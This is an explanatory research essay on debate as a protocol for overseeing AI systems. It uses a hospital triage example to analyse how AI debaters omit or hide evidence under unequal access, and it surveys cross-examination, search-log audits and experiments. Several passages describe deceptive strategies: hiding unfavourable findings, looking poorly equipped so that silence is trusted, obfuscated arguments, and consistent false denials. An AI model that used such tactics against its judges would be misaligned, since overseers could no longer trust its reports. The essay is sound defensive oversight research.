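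*Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, by Fluet and Lanzi, models a court in which a party can question its opponent to persuade the court that the opponent withheld relevant information. Without suitable safeguards, such questioning makes the court's decisions worse. In AI debate, the safeguards could include the penalty for failed accusations described earlier and a 50-word reply for the accused. With both rebuttals and both replies, the transcript could reach 1,200 words, a third more than before.

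Links to sources outside the transcript take few words. The waiting side could point to five omitted findings by item number in about 15 words. But the board member then has to open the documents and find the relevant passages. In Khan and colleagues' survey, 81% of judges said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding, so a bare link might persuade few of them.

A neutral summary could be more useful for a small file. Farina and colleagues discuss rules that make senders present evidence in a compressed form, such as the nutrition labels on American food. One-line summaries of the hospital's ten findings take about 115 words in total. The board member would then know that the trial existed, whatever the debaters chose to discuss. Someone without a stake in the answer would have to write the summaries, and each one would lose some detail. At the same rate, a file of 1,000 findings would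 need about 11,500 words.

The judge could also decide when to stop. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the right answer, and deducted 0.05 points each time the judge extended the debate. For a well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure, another round is worth the deduction if it has more than about an 11% chance of settling the question. Before the deduction, each round raised the score by an average of 0.09 points in human debates but only 0.01 in human consultancies.

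This gives the judge little protection against a successful omission, because the omission makes her confident enough to stop. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the opening statements and after any change in the judge's preferred answer. The protocol could also let each debater demand one extra round, because a debater is more likely than the judge to know that the opponent has left something out.

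### Whether longer debates help

Khan and colleagues tested debates of up to six rounds with AI judges. The judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy held up in longer debates, but that of the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo fell significantly after the second round. Consultancy improved with more rounds, perhaps because further questioning made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant. The researchers still used three rounds in their main experiments so that debaters could criticise each other in the second and defend themselves in the third.

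The additional rounds didn't help, which suggests that debaters weren't leaving out evidence mainly for lack of space. Poor choice of quotations was behind 67% of the human judges' mistakes in debates. The debater with the right answer often repeated a passage from an earlier round and left a decisive one unused. More words don't help a debater that fails to recognise its best evidence. However, the debaters were models from 2023, and newer ones may make better use of the extra space.

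The six-round test also doesn't show how many rounds human judges need. None of the judges surveyed said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% said more than three rounds would be useful.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference to judges' performance on code and logic problems. A single critique of the proposed solution provided most of the benefit of debate, at lower cost. But these judges could see the full solution, so neither model could hide evidence. The critic had also read the solution before writing, so its opening critique was already a reply. In the hospital debate, the two sides may write their openings without seeing each other's, and a later speech is then the only chance to point out what the other side left out.

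Rebuttals might also deter omissions without changing many verdicts. A debater that expects a reply has a reason to disclose the trial in its opening, and the reply may then add little. The code and logic experiments couldn't detect this effect because the researchers didn't train the models on debate outcomes. To measure it, researchers could train one set of debaters with a rebuttal round and another without, and count the material omissions in their opening speeches.

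## What happens when one debater has evidence the other lacks

Unlike a word limit, unequal access to evidence puts only one debater at a disadvantage. Suppose the supplier of the triage tool ran the sepsis trial itself and never published it. The debater arguing for adopting the tool now can search the supplier's records, while the debater arguing for waiting can search only the public web.

Private records are one of several ways for debaters to end up with different evidence:

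| Source of unequal access | In the hospital debate | Would sharing documents remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private tools or searches | Only one side can search the supplier's records | Yes, if the other side has time to read them |
| Different training data | One model remembers a report of the trial from its training | Only if the pool also contains that report |
| More computing time | One side can analyse 40,000 patient records and the other can analyse 500 | No |
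| Greater ability to find what matters | Both sides have the report, but only one notices the line about sepsis | No |

A debater can therefore lack a finding even when it has the raw data. If discovering that the tool misses sepsis would take a week of computing and the waiting side has an hour, then *a* in the exposure chain is close to zero for that finding.

### What debate experiments keep equal

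Researchers often describe their debates as having "information asymmetry", usually meaning a gap between the debaters and the judge rather than between the two debaters. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses the term for debates in which both debaters read the source text and the judge sees only the transcript. Liu and colleagues chose detective stories partly because each story gives both debaters equal access to a fixed set of evidence. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters in their 2026 experiments.

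Differences in ability are also usually between the debaters and the judge. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge further by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. An extra round in which the first debater answered its critic made this weakened judge more reliable, though it had given no advantage with the standard judge.

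A team at OpenAI that tested debates between people in 2019 assumed that AI debaters would be copies of one model, so each would know everything the other knew. One reader objected that the copies could still come to know different things if each spent its computing time studying its own side of the case. One proposed answer was to run both debaters on top of one network, so that they share its internal activity as well as its training. Debaters that search separately would still know different things as soon as they opened different pages.

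### When silence may mean ignorance

Unravelling worked in the earlier example because the hospital knew that the supplier had an audit certificate. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect their firm's share price but not its future earnings. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) explains that in the model Dye studied, a manager may have no information, and one who has some can pretend to have none. Unravelling fails because a manager who has no information cannot prove that they have none.

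Suppose the hospital thinks there is only an even chance the supplier has a certificate. Suppliers with good or fair grades still show their certificates. A silent supplier either has no certificate, in which case its tool is worth $60,000 on average, or is hiding a poor grade. Having no certificate is three times as likely, so the hospital pays a silent supplier $52,500. A supplier with a poor tool worth $30,000 now gains $22,500 by keeping quiet, however sceptical and well informed the hospital is.

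The same reasoning applies to a debater. Let a finding be equally likely to be good or bad for its side, and let *q* be the probability that the debater holds it. The debater shows the finding only if it is good. It stays silent if it lacks the finding, which has probability 1 − *q*, or if it holds a bad one, which has probability *q*/2. The chance that the finding is good, given silence, is:

*((1 − q)/2) / (1 − q/2) = (1 − q)/(2 − q)*

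| Probability that the debater holds the finding (*q*) | Chance that the finding is good, after silence | Chance that the debater is hiding a bad finding, after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

If the debater showed a bad finding, the judge would be certain it was bad, so the middle column also shows how much the debater gains by hiding one. The debater gains little when the judge is nearly sure it has the finding, and almost the maximum when the judge thinks it probably doesn't. This gives a debater with a powerful private search tool a reason to look poorly equipped.

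Punishing silence would also be unfair, because at *q* = 0.5 the judge would punish two debaters who had no evidence for every one who was hiding evidence.

An opponent can sometimes draw out evidence that it doesn't have. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider investors who learn bad news about a firm on their own. If the firm's managers then release information showing that things are better than investors feared, they reveal that they had withheld it. In the hospital debate, the waiting side might cite a similar tool that missed half of all patients with sepsis. The adopting side may then prefer to disclose that its own tool missed only 9 of 60. The tactic fails if the hidden finding is worse than what the judge already fears.

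Suspicion is harder to settle when the judge doesn't know how far back the evidence goes. Jiang's example is a new hedge fund that trades with its own money before it admits outside investors. The manager shows them recent returns but chooses where the record starts, so they can't rule out earlier losses, however long the record is. In Jiang's model, managers sometimes include early losses they could have cut off, partly because a fund with a shorter history can't imitate a long record. A debater that tests the triage tool every week could also start its record after a bad month. The protocol can prevent this by requiring the debater to disclose every test since a fixed date.

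### Placing the burden of proof

Silence from both debaters can still be informative if one of them was much more likely to have the evidence. In work published in 1994 and 1998, the economist Hyun Song Shin argued for placing the burden of proof on the better-informed side.

A small calculation shows why this makes sense. Suppose that a safety finding is equally likely to favour adopting or waiting, and that each debater shows it only if it helps. Let *q*ₐ be the probability that the adopting side holds it and *q*ᵥ the probability that the waiting side does. If neither side shows the finding, the chance that it favours adopting is:

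*(1 − q*ₐ*) / ((1 − q*ₐ*) + (1 − q*ᵥ*))*

Because it has the supplier's records, the adopting side might hold the finding 90% of the time, while the waiting side holds it 20% of the time. A finding that favoured adopting would stay hidden only 10% of the time, compared with 80% for one that favoured waiting. If neither side discloses the finding, the chance that it favours adopting is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. If both sides held it 90% of the time, that chance would be 50%, and the board member would learn nothing from the silence.

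The judge can use this only if she knows how unequal the access is. If she wrongly believed the two sides had the same records, she would stay at 50%. The protocol should therefore give her a list of the tools, documents and computing budget each debater had. Differences in training data and skill are much harder to list.

The burden also falls on honest debaters. If the side arguing for adoption searched the supplier's records properly and found no safety data, it would look as if it were hiding some. A complete log of its searches could help by partly proving that it had looked and found nothing, which Dye's manager had no way to prove. A debater who stayed silent and provided no log would then look suspicious again, which would restore some of the pressure to disclose.

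### What is left of the four rules

Unequal access to evidence weakens penalties more than the other rules. If the waiting side has only a 10% chance of holding the unpublished trial, the probability of exposure falls from 0.36 to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04. By the earlier formula, deterring an omission that gains 0.10 then takes a penalty of 2.4, far more than the value of a win. The adopting side can read everything the waiting side reads, so it still exposes the waiting side's omissions with probability 0.36, and a penalty of about 0.18 is enough to deter them. A penalty of 0.40 would therefore deter omissions by the debater with less evidence but not by the one with more.

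Software can check a quotation only if it has the source, which the supplier may refuse to hand over. Even if the software has the report, the waiting side can't supply the rest of a sentence that the adopting side cuts off before the exception for sepsis. The waiting side also can't refute a claim that the supplier's records contain no safety problems, so the debate has become a consultancy with respect to the private evidence.

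A protocol could verify quotations only from sources both sides can open. This would stop the adopting side from misusing the report, but it would also stop that side from quoting private evidence the board ought to hear. Courts require fuller disclosure from a lawyer who appears without an opponent, and the same reasoning could apply to a debater whose opponent is present but can't see the evidence.

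A counterargument section can still work, because it asks the side that has the trial to disclose it. If the waiting side would raise the trial only 5% of the time and the adopting side names it half the time, the board member hears about the trial with probability 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95, or about 53%. But this depends on the adopting side's candour. If it expected its opponent to miss the trial and named it only 10% of the time, the probability would be about 15%. Asking neutral copies of the model for the strongest objection, as suggested earlier, still works provided the copies can also read the supplier's records.

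A shared evidence pool directly reduces the inequality between debaters, but only if the protocol enforces deposits. Automatic deposits would cover the trial report, but the tool should also deposit the results of private analyses. Otherwise a debater could analyze the data in ten ways and deposit only the most favorable result.

Extra computing time for one side remains a problem even when both debaters have the same documents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a case so complicated that its opponent can only guess where the flaw is. If one debater presents a 64-step statistical analysis with one faulty step, and its opponent has time to check only eight steps at random, the opponent has a one-in-eight chance of finding the fault. Under the OpenAI team's rules, the judge assumed an argument was correct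 if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it, which would reward the side with more time.

This problem has a partial theoretical answer. Holland and colleagues describe research on prover-estimator debate, a format in which honest debaters can win with computing resources comparable to those of a dishonest opponent. The result depends on stability assumptions, and it does not show that an honest debater can beat an opponent with a hundred times its resources. The simplest protection is probably to give both sides the same computing budget.

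### Asking an earlier copy of the opponent

The OpenAI team proposed a form of cross-examination to stop debaters from changing what they meant. Suppose a debater claims there are five primes up to 10, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. It has counted 5 twice. When the opponent challenges either half, the debater picks whichever meaning of "between" makes that half true.

Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no record of which half the opponent later challenged, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it answers that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, there is only one prime in that range. If copies give contradictory answers, the opponent can quote them to the judge. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so only quoted answers count toward the word limit.

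A protocol could use the same method to make debaters commit to what they have found. It would save a copy of each debater after the searches and before the opening statements. The waiting side could then ask the adopting side's copy, "Have you found any test of the tool on patients with sepsis?"

- If the copy says yes, the waiting side learns about the trial and can ask for the report.
- If it says no, the adopting side has replaced an omission with a false statement.
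- If it refuses to answer, the waiting side can show the refusal to the board member.

This is weaker than the original version, because the OpenAI team assumed that the questioner knew everything the copy knew and so would know exactly which question to ask. The waiting side doesn't know the trial exists and may never think to ask about sepsis. A fixed list of questions would help. It would cover every test on patients, every known failure and every result the supplier decided not to publish.

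Cross-examination is also better at catching inconsistency than lies. If each of ten copies independently had a 20% chance of admitting that the trial took place, at least one would do so 89% of the time. But training may have taught all ten to deny it, and ten identical denials would look like strong evidence that there was no trial. Honest copies might disagree over a vague question, such as whether the records contain "serious concerns", so the questions need to be narrow and factual.

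### Checking the answer against the log

An auditor can use a log of searches to expose a consistent lie. If the adopting side's copy denies finding any test on patients with sepsis, but the auditor sees in the log that it opened the trial report, the auditor can prove the denial false even though the waiting side has never seen the report. The auditor should not be the opponent, so that the debater's searches stay private.

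Suppose the waiting side's questions cover the trial 60% of the time, and the auditor catches 90% of false denials. A debater that always denied having the trial would be caught 54% of the time. To deter an omission worth 25 percentage points, the penalty would have to exceed about 21 points. Cutting the board member's support in the verdict from 45% to just under 24% would be enough. Without the log, even an automatic loss was too weak a penalty to deter the omission.

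However, sparse checking can mislead a judge. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* (2026) reports an experiment with 106 questions about three invented worlds. Two copies of the openly available model Llama 3.3 70B read a page-long description of a world and argued for opposing answers. The judge couldn't read the description, but in some versions it could ask another model whether the text supported particular claims.

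| Questions the judge could ask | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

The perfect score with 20 questions comes from only 39 debates, against 318 for each of the other figures, so it is less certain. A few checks made both judges worse than no checks. About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes arose when the checking model wrongly marked an honest claim as false. In one case, the judge checked whether a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The text said the government had paid and didn't mention a dispute, but the checking model returned "no". About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes came from checking a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then accepting that debater's whole case.

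This experiment gave both debaters the same text, so it doesn't test unequal access. It does suggest that an auditor should give the board member the relevant passage from the trial report along with the yes-or-no answer. A log doesn't record anything a model works out without using a tool.

### Experiments with agents that know different things

No published oversight experiment seems to have given one debater evidence that its opponent lacked and measured how often the judge went wrong. Michael and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that debate extracts everything the debaters know. Researchers could easily build a direct test from that study's materials by deleting the decisive passage from the honest debater's copy of the story, leaving it in the dishonest debater's copy, and comparing the judge's accuracy with and without each rule.

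*Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (2025) describes the nearest existing design, which uses debate to improve answers based on retrieved documents. One agent answers from the documents, a challenger answers without them, and a judge picks the better answer. The design deliberately gives the agents unequal information because agents that all see the same documents may accept errors in them uncritically. But both agents revise their answers in response to each other, so neither has to defend a fixed side as a debater does. *Tool-MAD*, whose agents search different sources, gives its judge a score for how accurately each agent's answer reflects the documents it retrieved. A similar score could catch a debater that misrepresents private evidence, but an answer that accurately reported the waiting times and omitted the trial might still score well.

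*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest numbers on unequal evidence, but its agents cooperate. The study used 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and collected up to 30 documents for each. The system shares the half that best matches the question with all three agents and divides the rest among them, so with 30 documents each agent sees 15 shared ones and five that no other agent has. The agents make forecasts, read each other's reasons and forecast again.

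The system was right on 77.9% of questions, 4 to 8 percentage points better than the strongest alternatives. Its Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 12% to 18% better. Most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when all the agents had the same documents. Li and colleagues explain this with a model in which shared evidence produces shared mistakes. In the model, the correlation between two agents' errors falls from 1 when all their evidence is shared to 0.5 when shared and private evidence contribute equally to each agent's error.

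These agents had every reason to share what they knew, but the result still counts against giving debaters exactly the same evidence. A protocol could copy the split by sharing the most relevant documents and leaving each side some of its own, but an automatic ranking might place the sepsis trial among the private documents.

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, reaches a similar conclusion mathematically and calls debate between models with different knowledge understudied. Let *K* be the best score that the stronger model's answer could earn alone, and let *η* measure the useful knowledge that only the other model has. The gain from debate is:

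*√(K² + η²) − K*

The gain from debate is zero when the models know the same things. When *K* is 0.8, the gain rises from about 0.006 at *η* = 0.1 to about 0.2 at *η* = 0.6, so six times as much private knowledge makes debate about 32 times as valuable. The formula assumes that debate brings out everything either model knows. Young argues that competition achieves this because a debater that withholds useful knowledge loses to one that doesn't. That is plausible for knowledge that helps the debater's own side, but competition gives the adopting side no reason to produce the sepsis trial.

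Competition can also backfire when the best answer needs private knowledge from both sides. Suppose the adopting side knows which patients the tool misranks, and the waiting side knows of a quick check by nurses that would catch those errors. The board gets a plan worth 1.0 if both share what they know, but one worth only 0.6 if both argue only to win. In Young's model, each debater values the quality of the outcome but also receives a bonus for arguing to win. Once that bonus exceeds the 0.4 difference, the debater that speaks first does better by arguing to win, and its opponent then does the same. With a bonus of 0.5, the first speaker gets 1.1 by arguing to win and 1.0 by sharing, so the board never hears the plan that combines both sides' knowledge.
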